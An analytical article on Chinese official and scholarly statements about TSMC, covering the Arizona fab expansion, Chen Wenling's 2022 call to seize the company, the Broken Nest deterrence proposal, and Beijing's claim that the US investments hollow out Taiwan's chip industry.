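# Chinese statements on TSMC and Taiwan's chip industry

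## TSMC, the dispute over Taiwan, and who speaks for Beijing

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes computer chips to other companies' designs. It is by far the largest firm in that business, and most of its advanced factories, or fabs, are in Taiwan, which the People's Republic of China claims as its own territory. TSMC is also building a second base in Arizona, where it plans to invest US$265 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). In 2022, Chen Wenling, an economist at a Beijing think tank, called for China to seize the company. Chinese officials and newspapers accuse the Arizona plants of hollowing out Taiwan by removing the industry on which its economy and security depend, while government spokespeople comment on chip trade and offer cooperation. How much these statements reveal about policy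 depends heavily on who is speaking.

### What TSMC makes, and why AI needs it

TSMC says it founded the dedicated foundry business. A dedicated foundry makes chips for other companies and sells none of its own, so a company such as Nvidia can design processors without owning a chip factory and have them made without giving its designs to a competitor.

Engineers name each generation of chipmaking by a length in nanometres, most recently 7, 5, 3 and 2. The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors in the same area and does more computation per watt. AI systems need enormous amounts of computation, so their processors are made with the newer processes. The most advanced process in mass production is 2 nanometres, which TSMC began using for high-volume production in the last quarter of 2025, according to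 Focus Taiwan (2026). In that quarter, 7-nanometre and newer processes brought in 74% of TSMC's wafer revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips are made with one of these processes. In a statement published by TSMC (2024), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company's AI work "would not have been possible without them". A customer's praise in a press release is weak evidence by itself, but the market figures support it.

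Packaging creates a further dependence on Taiwan. After the wafer (the silicon disc that carries many chips at once) leaves the fab, the maker still has to join each AI processor to stacks of fast memory in a single module. Nvidia and Apple already have chips made in Arizona, but most still go back to Taiwan for advanced packaging, according to t.media, which cites Reuters.

TSMC held a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, a research firm cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). In *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 蘇 (2026) reports that South Korea's Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4%, and that AI server chips helped fill TSMC's 5/4- and 3-nanometre lines. In *Taiwan at the Core*, Tung (2026), Taiwan's representative in Singapore, puts the share for Taiwan as a whole at over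 78%.

These shares cover both old and new processes, so a chip for a washing machine counts just as an AI processor does. A rough minimum for TSMC's share of advanced chips alone can be calculated from them. If 74% of TSMC's revenue comes from 7-nanometre and newer chips, those chips make up about 54% of the entire foundry market. Samsung and SMIC together have 11.3% of that market, and no smaller foundry sells such chips in quantity. Even if everything Samsung and SMIC sold were that advanced, which is certainly not the case, TSMC would still have 54 parts in 65, or about 83%, of advanced foundry sales. The calculation mixes two different quarters, treats wafer revenue as if it were all revenue, and leaves out Intel, which makes chips chiefly for itself, so it supports an estimate no more precise than "roughly four-fifths or more".

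### The claim to Taiwan and the silicon shield

The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan, but it holds that the island is part of China and that unification is an internal matter. Zhu Fenglian, a spokesperson for the Taiwan Affairs Office (TAO), the Chinese government body for Taiwan policy, restated this position on 25 March 2026. She said Beijing would strive for "peaceful reunification" under the formula "one country, two systems", but would never promise to renounce force, according to a translation by Taiwan Security Monitor, a project at George Mason University. Taiwan has its own armed forces and an elected government, which rejects Beijing's claim. In September 2026, during Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, Taiwan's foreign ministry rejected his remarks on Taiwan, Focus Taiwan reported. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) has held power in Taipei since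 2016, and Beijing accuses it of seeking formal independence.

The "silicon shield" is the idea that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island from a Chinese attack. It might do so in two ways. Chinese manufacturers also buy Taiwanese chips, so a war that stopped the fabs would hurt China. The United States would also have a reason to defend Taiwan, because its largest technology companies could not replace the supply. Neither effect is certain. The same dependence makes TSMC a prize, which is how Chen treated it, and the United States would have less reason to help if it could make enough advanced chips at home.

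Reporters asked Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, about that last worry on 2 July 2026. According to *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (Tseng, Lin and Chao, 2026), he replied that TSMC had announced 16 fabs and advanced packaging plants in Taiwan and that the United States would never have so many. That settles where most of the production will be, but not quite the matter of the shield, which depends on whether American buyers could manage without the Taiwanese part. On that point, the Arizona chips that go back to Taiwan for packaging are better evidence for Kung's side than the number of plants, at least until TSMC opens its American packaging plants.

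### How the Arizona plan grew

On 15 May 2020, TSMC (2020) announced a fab in Arizona that would make 20,000 wafers a month on the 5-nanometre process from 2024. The company expected to spend about US$12 billion on it between 2021 and 2029. On 6 December 2022, at a ceremony in Phoenix attended by President Joe Biden, TSMC (2022) said that it had started on a second fab and that the two would cost about US$40 billion. On 8 April 2024, it announced a third, which took the total above US$65 billion. It also reported a preliminary agreement with the US government for up to US$6.6 billion in grants and up to US$5 billion in loans under the CHIPS and Science Act, the American law that subsidises domestic chipmaking. By then, the second fab's planned opening had slipped from 2026 to 2028.

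On 4 March 2025 TSMC (2025) added US$100 billion for three more fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre. This more than doubled the total, to US$165 billion. By then the first fab had been in volume production for some months.

Tariffs became part of the dispute in 2026. On 15 January the offices that serve in place of embassies between Washington and Taipei signed a memorandum on investment. Under its terms, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, Taiwanese companies will make at least US$250 billion of new direct investments in the United States, Taiwan will provide credit guarantees for at least US$250 billion more, and the American "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods will not exceed 15%.

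Section 232 of a U.S. trade law lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. Under the deal's terms for chips, a Taiwanese company building new capacity in the United States may import up to 2.5 times that capacity free of Section 232 duties during construction, and up to 1.5 times once the plant is complete. A firm building a plant for 100,000 wafers a year could import the equivalent of 250,000 duty-free during construction and 150,000 afterward. A broader trade agreement followed in February, and USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* noted that Taipei would have to submit it to the legislature for review.

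TSMC announced a further US$100 billion investment in Arizona on 16 July 2026. NIST (2026), an agency of the Commerce Department, presented the investment as a result of the January deal and put the new total at US$265 billion, for 12 fabs and packaging plants. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, attributed it to demand from American customers, which is compatible with NIST's explanation. Wei would not say whether the company would spend the money over three years or five. The pace depends mostly on the market and customer orders, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026). At the same event, Wei said that TSMC would build 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years. TSMC already runs 19 advanced facilities there, according to the economics ministry, which expects the company to have much more advanced capacity at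 home than abroad (quoted in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026).

### US$265 billion announced, US$44 billion approved

TSMC needs permission from Taiwan's government for its overseas investments. On 2 July 2026 the economics ministry approved a US$20 billion investment in the company's Arizona subsidiary, which brought the approved total to US$44 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026). This total and the US$265 billion figure for the plan measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that five-sixths of the plan still lacked a permit or that somebody had exaggerated.

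The ministry's investment reviewers explained the gap between approved and announced investment in Newtalk's *台積電赴美投資核准達440億美元 經部：預期持續送件審查* (2026). They examine only the equity capital that TSMC puts into its American subsidiary, not everything it spends in the United States. TSMC's board agrees on an injection and the company then applies for approval, at no fixed interval and in no fixed amount. The reviewers expect more applications because TSMC has publicly promised to invest much more. The US$265 billion is a spending plan with no end date. The subsidiary can also pay for construction with loans, grants or its own earnings, so the approved equity may never reach the announced total, even if TSMC builds every plant.

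In billions of US dollars, the two running totals compare as follows:

| Date | Announced by TSMC | Equity approved in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 12 | 0 |
| December 2020 | 12 | 3.5 |
| December 2022 | 40 | 3.5 |
| September 2023 | 40 | 11.5 |
| April 2024 | over 65 | 11.5 |
| September 2024 | over 65 | 24 |
| March 2025 | 165 | 24 |
| 2 July 2026 | 165 | 44 |
| 16 July 2026 | 265 | 44 |

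The latest approval came two weeks before the latest announcement, so the US$44 billion relates to the older US$165 billion plan. Press reports differ on whether there have been six approvals or seven, probably because the ministry gave two in December 2020, one of US$30 million to set up the subsidiary and another of US$3.47 billion to fund it. Neither column shows what TSMC has spent.

The approvals matter politically because they make Taiwan's government a party to the move. Reviewers cleared US$5 billion for Arizona in June 2024 on the basis that Taiwan remained a major hub for TSMC and that the company made its most advanced chips there, Wang reported in the Taipei Times article *TSMC obtains approval for US$10.26bn investment*.

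### Whose words count as policy

Foreign headlines often attribute to "China" whatever a Chinese person has said about TSMC. The speakers differ a great deal in authority.

Leaders' speeches, laws and white papers (long government policy statements) carry the most authority. They include the 2005 Anti-Secession Law, which provides for "non-peaceful means" against Taiwan in certain circumstances, and the August 2022 white paper on Taiwan. These texts are the best evidence of policy because they commit the state and lower-ranking officials keep to their wording. However, they deal with sovereignty and force and rarely mention individual companies, so the absence of TSMC from them proves little either way.

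The spokespeople of the TAO and the ministries come next. They speak on the record for the government, and their statements show its current position and which grievances it wants to press that month. They seldom make new policy. A formal commerce ministry notice that restricts an export has legal effect, so it belongs with the laws, whatever the spokesperson adds.

Xinhua, the state news agency, and People's Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, carry less authority than the officials they report on. An official text they print in full keeps its original authority. Their own commentaries show which arguments the party's leadership wants to spread, and People's Daily reserves certain pen names for its more important commentaries.

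Global Times is also a party-owned paper, part of the People's Daily group, but its editors take a louder, more nationalist tone. Its editorials are evidence of what the party is happy for nationalists to read, but poor evidence of what the government will do. The paper also reports official briefings. *Taiwan island's DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island's competitive industries* (2026) is one such report, so its quotations carry a spokesperson's authority, even though the newspaper's own opinions would not.

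Scholars at think tanks rank lower still, including those at institutes under state supervision. Chen was chief economist at one of these, the China Center for International Economic Exchanges (CCIEE), which the state planning agency oversees. A scholar in that position may be testing an idea for officials, repeating what officials say in private, or speaking only for themselves, and an outsider usually cannot tell which. Chen's speech shows that someone near policy circles can say such a thing in public, but a reader would want an official source that agrees before treating it as policy. Anonymous social media accounts rank lowest. Their posts show that a view circulates and that censors have not removed it, though the lack of removal means little because censors overlook a great deal.

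This order ranks speakers by how far their words commit the state, not by how candid they are. A leader has reasons to conceal a plan that a retired official or a careless professor might let slip.

### How a TAO briefing works

Much of the official comment on TSMC comes from the TAO's press conferences, which were held on consecutive Wednesdays in the spring of 2026. The record follows a fixed form in which a reporter asks a question, often a long one, and the spokesperson answers. On 1 April, in Taiwan Security Monitor's translation, a reporter noted that Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, had praised a "non-red supply chain", meaning one without China. The reporter then said that "public opinion on the island" favoured joining the mainland's robotics industry in areas such as semiconductors, and that more and more people in Taiwan saw embracing the mainland as the only viable option. Asked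 to comment, the spokesperson, Zhang Han, agreed.

The answers show signs of preparation. Asked on 25 March about Taiwan's infrastructure after unification, Zhu Fenglian gave the length of the mainland's highways (5.49 million kilometres) and high-speed railways (50,400 kilometres), and the share of prefecture-level cities that its airports serve. Zhu added that 23 of the 109 major projects in the new five-year plan were for infrastructure. Zhu also presented the reply as the next in a series, begun the week before, on how life in Taiwan would improve, so the question is very unlikely to have been a surprise.

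A briefing, including the choice of questions, is good evidence of what the TAO wants to say, but it is no evidence that a question's premise is true. When a reporter asked on 8 July 2026 about heightened concerns in Taiwan that TSMC was turning into "USMC", the spokesperson, Chen Binhua, took the concern as given and blamed the DPP for it. Global Times ended its report with the US$44 billion in approved investment, a figure it took from media reports and did not attribute to Chen.

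## Chen Wenling's call to seize TSMC, and official statements on force

The best-known Chinese statement about TSMC comes from a speech by the economist Chen Wenling, not from a TAO briefing. Chen gave the speech on 30 May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, at a forum of the Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies, a think tank at Renmin University in Beijing. Guancha, a nationalist news and commentary website, published the text about a week later under a headline that eeNews Europe's *China must seize TSMC if the US tightens sanctions, says economist* translates as "We can't let TSMC move to the US".

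Chen's speech was about how China should prepare for American containment, and Taiwan was only one part of it. The fullest English version is in Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar*. Chen wanted China to work out which of its strengths would frighten its opponents most, and to use them to slow any attempt to cut it out of supply chains and scientific cooperation. Chen said China should support Russia "openly, reasonably and by every possible means", with more trade and joint exercises, and should link the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme, to the Eurasian Economic Union, a Russian-led trade bloc. Chen also expected food, energy and refugee crises in Europe, and thought China could draw the Europeans closer by offering help.

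### "Seize" or "get hold of"

Most foreign readers saw Bloomberg's translation. In the trade journal AJOT's copy, Chen said that if the West imposed "destructive sanctions" like those on Russia, "we must recover Taiwan". She added that, especially in rebuilding supply chains, "we must seize TSMC". Chinascope's translation has "get hold of" instead of "seize", and includes both TSMC "and other companies that originally belonged to China".

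"Seize" implies force, while "get hold of" could also mean a purchase or political pressure. This difference matters little next to a sentence about recovering Taiwan. The plural is more important because it would extend Chen's demand to other Taiwanese companies, perhaps the foundry UMC or the chip designer MediaTek.

The translations also differ on whether the sanctions condition applies to seizing TSMC. eeNews Europe put the recovery of Taiwan and the seizure of TSMC in one sentence, making both conditional on sanctions. Chinascope put them in separate sentences, and the second gives the restructuring of supply chains as the only reason for getting hold of TSMC. The eeNews Europe version makes more practical sense, since China could hardly seize fabs in Taiwan without controlling the island or at least its government.

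Chen then said that TSMC was speeding up its transfer to the United States, where it would build six factories, and that China must not let the transfer succeed. This remark fits the condition about sanctions less well, because TSMC was already building in Arizona in May 2022, with no sanctions on the Russian scale in sight. Guancha's headline also omits the condition. Chen most likely meant that China should seize TSMC if sanctions led it to take Taiwan, but should stop the move to Arizona in any case. The figure of six factories came from press reports. TSMC had announced one fab by then, as Bloomberg pointed out, and its public plans did not reach six until March 2025.

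Chen called for China to seize TSMC if the US imposed sanctions like those against Russia, which included freezing its central bank's reserves. In the eeNews Europe headline, the condition is "if the US tightens sanctions", which is too broad. Washington had already restricted sales to Chinese chip companies and has tightened those rules since, so that condition would have been met several times.

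Even that threshold has a problem, as Bloomberg noticed, because the West imposed those sanctions only after Russia had invaded Ukraine. Sanctions that severe would probably follow an attack on Taiwan, so they could hardly be the reason for one. China might provoke them in another way, such as by arming Russia, and Chen recommended open support for Russia in the same speech. On that reading, the passage is a deterrent threat that the West would lose Taiwan's chips if it punished China for helping Russia.

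### Whether TSMC "originally belonged to China"

TSMC has never belonged to the People's Republic or to a mainland company. Taiwan's government founded it in 1987 with the Dutch electronics company Philips and private investors, and its shares now trade in Taipei and New York.

A couple of months after Chen's call, a commentator on the Chinese-language website of Global Times described TSMC very differently. In *卷入美国对华芯片战,台企需谨慎*, 王 put the foreign shareholding at 78% and the Taiwanese government's at 6.4%, and concluded that TSMC was in substance a Taiwanese company under the control of American capital. That conclusion overstates American control. The largest holder 王 listed, Citibank with 20.5%, keeps its shares on behalf of the many investors who buy TSMC's certificates in New York, and such scattered shareholders don't run a company. The figures do show that most of the property China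 would be taking is foreign-owned.

Chen's phrase makes sense only if China's claim to sovereignty over Taiwan extends to the companies on the island. But sovereignty over a territory does not give a state ownership of the private companies there, so a reader could accept Beijing's whole position on Taiwan without accepting that TSMC ever belonged to China.

### An economist's condition and Beijing's conditions

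Chen was deputy director and chief economist of CCIEE, a think tank, but held no post in Taiwan affairs or the military. CCIEE sits under a planning agency that deals with industrial policy, so its work was close to what she said about supply chains but not to what she said about recovering Taiwan. Bloomberg nevertheless called her remarks some of the most prominent evidence of how Beijing sees Taiwan's chip industry, a strong claim to base on one economist's speech. TSMC declined to comment. Bloomberg's report, which the Taipei Times also printed on 8 June, quotes no Chinese official endorsing or disowning the speech.

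Official texts are better evidence because they set out when Beijing would use force. Article 8 of the 2005 Anti-Secession Law lists three circumstances: separatists bring about Taiwan's secession, major incidents occur that would entail secession, or the possibilities for peaceful unification are "completely exhausted". The list does not include foreign sanctions or the loss of an industry.

The PRC State Council published its latest white paper on Taiwan about two months after the speech, within a week of a visit to the island by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. *The Taiwan Question and China’s “Reunification” in the New Era* (2022) kept force as a last resort against separatism and "external interference". These conditions are open to interpretation, since Beijing alone would decide when peaceful means had run out and could call severe sanctions interference.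 Still, Chen tied the recovery of Taiwan to an economic injury, whereas the law ties the use of force to Taiwan's status.

### "Broken Nest" and "definitely not for TSMC"

eeNews Europe suggested that the speech may also have been a response to an American proposal. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris 2021), a paper in the US Army War College's journal, looked for a way to deter an invasion of Taiwan without threatening a war between great powers. McKinney and Harris believed that China could probably overrun the island even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that China's military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 hours to respond. This account comes from one unnamed person, but it explains why they gave up on using force to stop an invasion (deterrence by denial) and turned to ensuring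 that conquest would do China more harm than good (deterrence by punishment).

The title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest. McKinney and Harris wanted Taiwan to threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. They argued that this would halt China's high-tech industries in the middle of a war and do damage for years afterwards, citing a figure that China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020. They recognized that the threat would be hard to believe, because Taiwan would be wrecking its own most valuable industry. They therefore suggested an automatic mechanism that an invasion would trigger, along with plans to evacuate the engineers. They added that Taiwan could also aim missiles at chip plants on the mainland. As a precedent, they cited Sweden's threat to destroy its iron ore mines to deter Nazi Germany.

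Press coverage focused on the demolition and mostly left out the rest of the plan, which included preparations for armed resistance in Taiwan and military build-ups by neighbours such as Japan. The plan presented none of these measures as sufficient alone. It also called for Washington to reassure Beijing by stating plainly that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence.

McKinney, Harris and Chan (2022) debated the plan in *Broken Nest*, a podcast released the following March. Eric Chan, a strategist at US Air Force headquarters, argued that Xi Jinping had already accepted heavy economic losses for political ends, in Hong Kong and in his crackdown on technology companies, and would fear losing food and fuel more than losing chips. Chan added that TSMC's headquarters are about seven miles from a likely landing area, so the fighting would probably hit the fabs even if nobody meant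 to destroy them. Harris replied that a guaranteed loss deters more than a probable one. That is true, but if an invasion would probably ruin the fabs anyway, the explicit threat only makes a probable loss certain, and making it would do Taiwan's leaders serious political harm at home.

The TAO replied quickly with an article posted on its website on 23 December 2021, which said that "the mainland's pursuit of cross-strait reunification is definitely not for TSMC", according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. The article was probably a commentary, though the sentence is sometimes quoted as a spokesperson's statement. Data Center Dynamics called it an article and named neither a spokesperson nor an author, and it appeared on a Thursday, while the TAO usually holds its briefings on Wednesdays. The office presumably agreed with what it posted, but the sentence commits the government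 less than a spokesperson's answer at a briefing would.

The sentence is plainly right about the origins of Beijing's claim to Taiwan, which dates from 1949, 38 years before TSMC existed. But the company may still play a part in Beijing's thinking now. The East Asian Institute (2023) in Singapore judged that TSMC's dominance gives China "more reason to seek unification", as a route to a breakthrough in chip technology. Chen's speech, five months after the TAO's article, supports that judgment.

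The article also denied a claim the Americans had not made. In the podcast with McKinney and Chan, Harris said that he and his co-author had never argued that China wants Taiwan for its chip industry, only that China depends on the chips and so fears losing them. He called the misreading common. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【錯誤】網傳影片「摧毀台積電!美國真的宣布了!美國財政部長葉倫親口確認」?* (2022), for example, attributed to the paper the view that capturing TSMC was one of China's main purposes in using force. But it was right on the larger point that the proposal was its authors' personal opinion, not American policy.

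### American talk of destroying the fabs, and the TAO's answer

The idea spread beyond a military journal. Hioe (2022), writing in the Taiwanese magazine New Bloom, reported that Bloomberg had quoted unnamed sources in October 2022 on plans in the Biden administration to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy the fabs if China invaded. A month later Robert O'Brien, Donald Trump's former national security adviser, said he did not think the United States would ever let China take the factories intact. In May 2023 Hioe (2023) described how people in Taiwan reacted to a similar remark by Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman. Media close to the Kuomintang, the main opposition party, presented it as proof that America was an unreliable ally, and Moulton complained of selective editing. Neither man could commit the United States, because O'Brien was out of office when he spoke and Moulton was only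 one member of Congress.

Before Trump chose him for a senior Pentagon post, Elbridge Colby had argued repeatedly for destroying TSMC's fabs. When people objected that this was for Taiwan to decide, he wrote that it was "not just a Taiwanese decision". The TAO spokesperson Chen Binhua responded on 15 January 2025. Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025) reported him as saying that some Americans saw TSMC as meat on a chopping block, which they would destroy if they could not have it. He told people in Taiwan that the more the DPP relied on the United States, the more harm it would bring them.

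Chen Binhua was speaking on the record as a spokesperson, so his statement has an authority that Chen Wenling's speech lacks. But it describes Colby's position selectively. In the Global Times report, Colby would destroy the fabs "if a conflict breaks out" in the Taiwan Strait. Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict* gives his condition as a Chinese invasion. Leaving out the invader makes the Americans appear to be the only danger to the plants. Still, Chen Binhua had a real grievance, since Colby was claiming a say over Taiwanese property without Taiwan's consent. Chen Binhua's reported reply contains no promise about what China would do with TSMC.

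### Whether a seized TSMC could operate

In a CNN interview released on 31 July 2022, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that nobody could control the company by force and that an invasion would make its factories inoperable (Kao 2022, *No winners if China invades*). He explained that an advanced chip factory works only in constant contact with companies in Europe, Japan and the United States. These companies supply materials, chemicals and spare parts, according to a summary of the interview on Cofacts, a Taiwanese fact-checking site. Liu also mentioned engineering software. He added that a shutdown would cut off China's supply of its most advanced components, and that this should make Beijing think twice.

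Liu had an obvious interest in persuading Beijing of this, but the facts support his claim. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on TSMC's wafers, and its engineers help keep them running. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used with them. China has no equal substitute for either. An occupier might keep some older production lines running for a time on stored materials, and might learn something from dismantling the equipment, but neither would give it a working source of advanced AI chips.

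Chen Wenling proposed seizing TSMC in response to sanctions like those on Russia. Her plan would fail because such sanctions would stop deliveries from the American, Japanese and European suppliers the fabs depend on. China would acquire the fabs when it was least able to run them. This dependence also weakens the case for destroying them. The CFR, an American think tank, argued in *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* that Washington can keep China from inheriting a working TSMC without doing so.

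Liu's argument is weaker if there is no attack. The Baker Institute (2024), a think tank at Rice University, considers a "coercive takeover" of TSMC separately from a long outage, and names the scenario after the Škoda Works, a large Czech arms manufacturer. Germany acquired Škoda undamaged in March 1939, when it occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia without a battle, and the company's tanks and guns then served the German army. A Taiwanese government that gave in to a blockade or a threat of war might likewise hand over TSMC with its buildings intact and many of its engineers still at work.

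The comparison fits TSMC's buildings better than its supplies. Škoda could keep making guns from steel and coal within Germany's reach, while TSMC would still need ASML and the Japanese chemical companies. Their governments would have to decide whether to let them keep supplying a company under Beijing's control. That decision would be harder than after an invasion, because no bombardment would have stopped production and their own industries would still want the chips. Cutting TSMC off would cause the shortage they feared, but continuing to supply it would let China control most of the world's advanced chipmaking and choose who received the chips. O'Brien raised this danger in Army Technology's *US Won’t Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*, where he compared an intact TSMC in Chinese hands to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and thought its monopoly might be even stronger.

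Chen's proposal therefore has a reasonable chance of producing chips only if China takes over TSMC without a war. Even then, foreign governments would have to prefer a Chinese-controlled TSMC to no TSMC at all. Each fab that opens in Arizona makes it easier for them to reject that outcome, which gives Beijing a practical reason to object to the American plants.

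## The charge that the Arizona plants hollow out Taiwan

Officials in Beijing present their objection to the Arizona plants as concern for Taiwan. They accuse the United States of stripping the island of its best industry with the help of the island's own government. Over about four years of statements, the argument has taken six steps:

1. Washington pressures TSMC to build in the United States.
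2. The DPP agrees because it wants American support for independence.
3. Factories, technology and engineers leave Taiwan.
4. Taiwan loses the industry on which its economy rests.
5. Washington no longer needs Taiwan and abandons it.
6. Taiwan should therefore work with the mainland.

Zhang and Shi (2025), in *Hollowing out of TSMC not beneficial for Taiwan*, come closest to making the whole argument in one article. They wrote for China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper, three weeks after TSMC added US$100 billion to its Arizona plans. They quote Zou Zhiqiang, an official of a US-based group that campaigns for unification, who expected Washington to discard Taiwan like a used chess piece. To support a turn to the mainland, they cite the TAO spokesperson Chen Binhua, who said that cross-strait trade grew 9.4% in 2024, to US$293 billion, and that cutting those ties made no economic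 sense.

### From a newspaper editorial to the TAO

Global Times made the charge in a December 2022 editorial, the week of TSMC's ceremony in Phoenix. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese newspaper vents anger at TSMC over new Arizona fab*, the editorial called the investment "a dark turn" for the chip industry, claimed that Washington had tricked TSMC into it, and accused both Washington and the DPP of "hollowing out" Taiwan. The Chinese government had so far said nothing about the plant, so the charge had only a nationalist newspaper's authority behind it.

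The TAO had taken up the charge by March 2024. After three prominent figures in Taiwan's chip industry published an article warning that the CHIPS Act could undercut TSMC, the TAO's Chen Binhua called their concerns "not alarmist", according to Xinhua's *Warning of US CHIPS Act's impact on TSMC not alarmist* (2024). He then invited Taiwanese companies to bring their strengths to the mainland and promised them equal treatment and more policy support there. None of the later briefings makes this invitation so openly.

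On 11 December 2024 Zhu Fenglian said that TSMC had become the DPP's "pledge of allegiance" to the United States, according to Global Times' *Mainland spokesperson warns of harm to Taiwan's industries* (2024). The Chinese expression is almost certainly *toumingzhuang*, the crime a recruit commits to prove himself to a bandit gang in the classic novel *Water Margin*, and the English version loses the insult. Citing public opinion in Taiwan, Zhu also said that TSMC would sooner or later become an "American Semiconductor Manufacturing Company". The original is a pun that replaces the character for Taiwan in TSMC's Chinese name with the one for America, and translators have since also rendered it as "U.S. TSMC" and "USMC".

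Zhu's warning that Washington would abandon its "pawn" also works as a pun in Chinese. Dotson (2023) explains in *Chinese Information Operations against Taiwan* that "chess piece" and "discarded thing" are both *qizi*, with different tones.

In February 2025, after American press reports that TSMC might buy a stake in Intel, Zhu accused the DPP of giving chip companies away as "souvenirs". She repeated, without offering evidence, that people in Taiwan feared a "US Semiconductor Manufacturing Co", according to Free Malaysia Today's *China says Taiwan seeks to give away chip industry to US*.

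The language grew harsher that year. In April, according to Global Times' *It is only a matter of time* (2025), Zhu called President Lai a "professional traitor of Taiwan" who would eventually hand over the chip industry. In December, Lai said he supported TSMC's expansion in the United States, Japan and Europe "to promote global prosperity and progress". Chen Binhua replied that this meant the "outflow and depletion" of assets that generations of Taiwanese had built, according to Xinhua's *DPP authorities slammed for hollowing out Taiwan's industrial strengths* (2025).

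The tariff deal of January 2026 gave the TAO numbers to cite. On 14 January, the day before the signing, Zhu called the deal "economic plunder", in Taiwan Security Monitor's translation. A week later, a reporter told her colleague Peng Qing'en that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wanted to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply-chain capacity to the United States during Trump's term. Peng answered that the "technology island" would then become a "hollow island", according to Taiwan Security Monitor. He also put the cost of the deal at US$500 billion, or NT$680,000 for every person in Taiwan, and called it a political "donation". The per-person figure is calculated correctly, but "donation" is the wrong word, because the companies will own what they build and the credit guarantees cost Taiwan money only if borrowers default.

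At the July 2026 briefing, Chen Binhua again used the phrase "token of allegiance" and said the DPP was giving up the roots of Taiwan's industry for so-called "support" from Washington, Global Times reported.

Throughout these statements, the Americans take TSMC and the DPP gives it away, while the company itself appears as a victim or a gift and hardly ever makes its own decisions. The TAO also keeps attributing the fear to people in Taiwan. The main change is that government spokespeople now repeat a charge that only a newspaper made in 2022. The blame has also shifted from America for tricking TSMC towards the DPP for selling it. The invitation to the mainland has faded, and in January 2026 Peng offered Taiwan a "strong motherland as backing" but no particular business opportunity. The prediction has never had a date, so it cannot be proved wrong. Zhu said in both December 2024 and April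 2025 that the loss was only a matter of time.

### A smaller share of a larger output

The third and fourth steps depend on a confusion between Taiwan's share of production and its output. Suppose that Taiwan makes 100 units of advanced chips and Arizona makes 5. Some years later Taiwan makes 150 and Arizona 50. Taiwan's share has dropped from 95% to 75%, which sounds like a drain, yet its output has risen by half. (The numbers are invented.)

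When Global Times first complained, TSMC expected its first two Arizona fabs to make 600,000 wafers a year, according to the South China Morning Post. That was about 4% of the roughly 15 million it could make worldwide, although the 15 million includes many wafers of older chips.

The plan has since grown. In April 2025 TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors that about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips would be in Arizona once the US$165 billion plan was complete. This is the latest known split from TSMC, and the extra US$100 billion announced in July 2026 may raise Arizona's share. If Taiwan starts with all of this capacity and ends with 70%, its capacity shrinks only if the total grows by less than 43%. The total should grow by far more than that, because TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in volume only at the end of 2025. Focus Taiwan reported in July 2026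 that the company expected sales to rise by over 40% that year, though part of such a rise comes from higher prices.

Lutnick's 40% would be harder on Taiwan, but how hard depends on whether it means moving existing plants or building new ones. If TSMC dismantled two-fifths of its Taiwanese fabs and shipped them to Phoenix, "hollow island" would be a fair description. If the United States ended up with 40% of a larger industry, Taiwan would still make more than before as long as the total grew by more than two-thirds. TSMC has announced plans for new plants in both places, including 13 more in Taiwan.

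TSMC has sent engineers to Arizona. About half of the 2,200 people at the site had reportedly come from Taiwan, according to International Intrigue's *Will the world’s top chipmaker defy the sceptics?*. That is roughly 1,100 of TSMC's more than 80,000 employees. They probably include some of the most experienced, since their job was to get a new fab running, but many will return when their postings end.

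Taipei usually replies by talking about technology rather than quantity. In November 2024 Kuo Jyh-huei, then economics minister, said that TSMC would definitely make 2-nanometre chips in the United States but would keep its most advanced and critical technology in Taiwan. Global Times included his remark in its report of the TAO's attack. After the July 2026 announcement, the Cabinet said that it would work to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan. The facts supported this reply as of 2025, when TSMC did its main research in Taiwan, employed most of its best engineers there and made its newest chips only there, according to Dataconomy.

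Still, the process that counts as "most advanced" changes over time. TSMC plans to mass-produce a later process, called A14, from 2028. Once A14 is in production in Taiwan, the company could make any number of 2-nanometre chips in Arizona without breaking Taipei's promise. A better measure is how many years pass before a new process reaches Arizona, and Taipei has promised no minimum.

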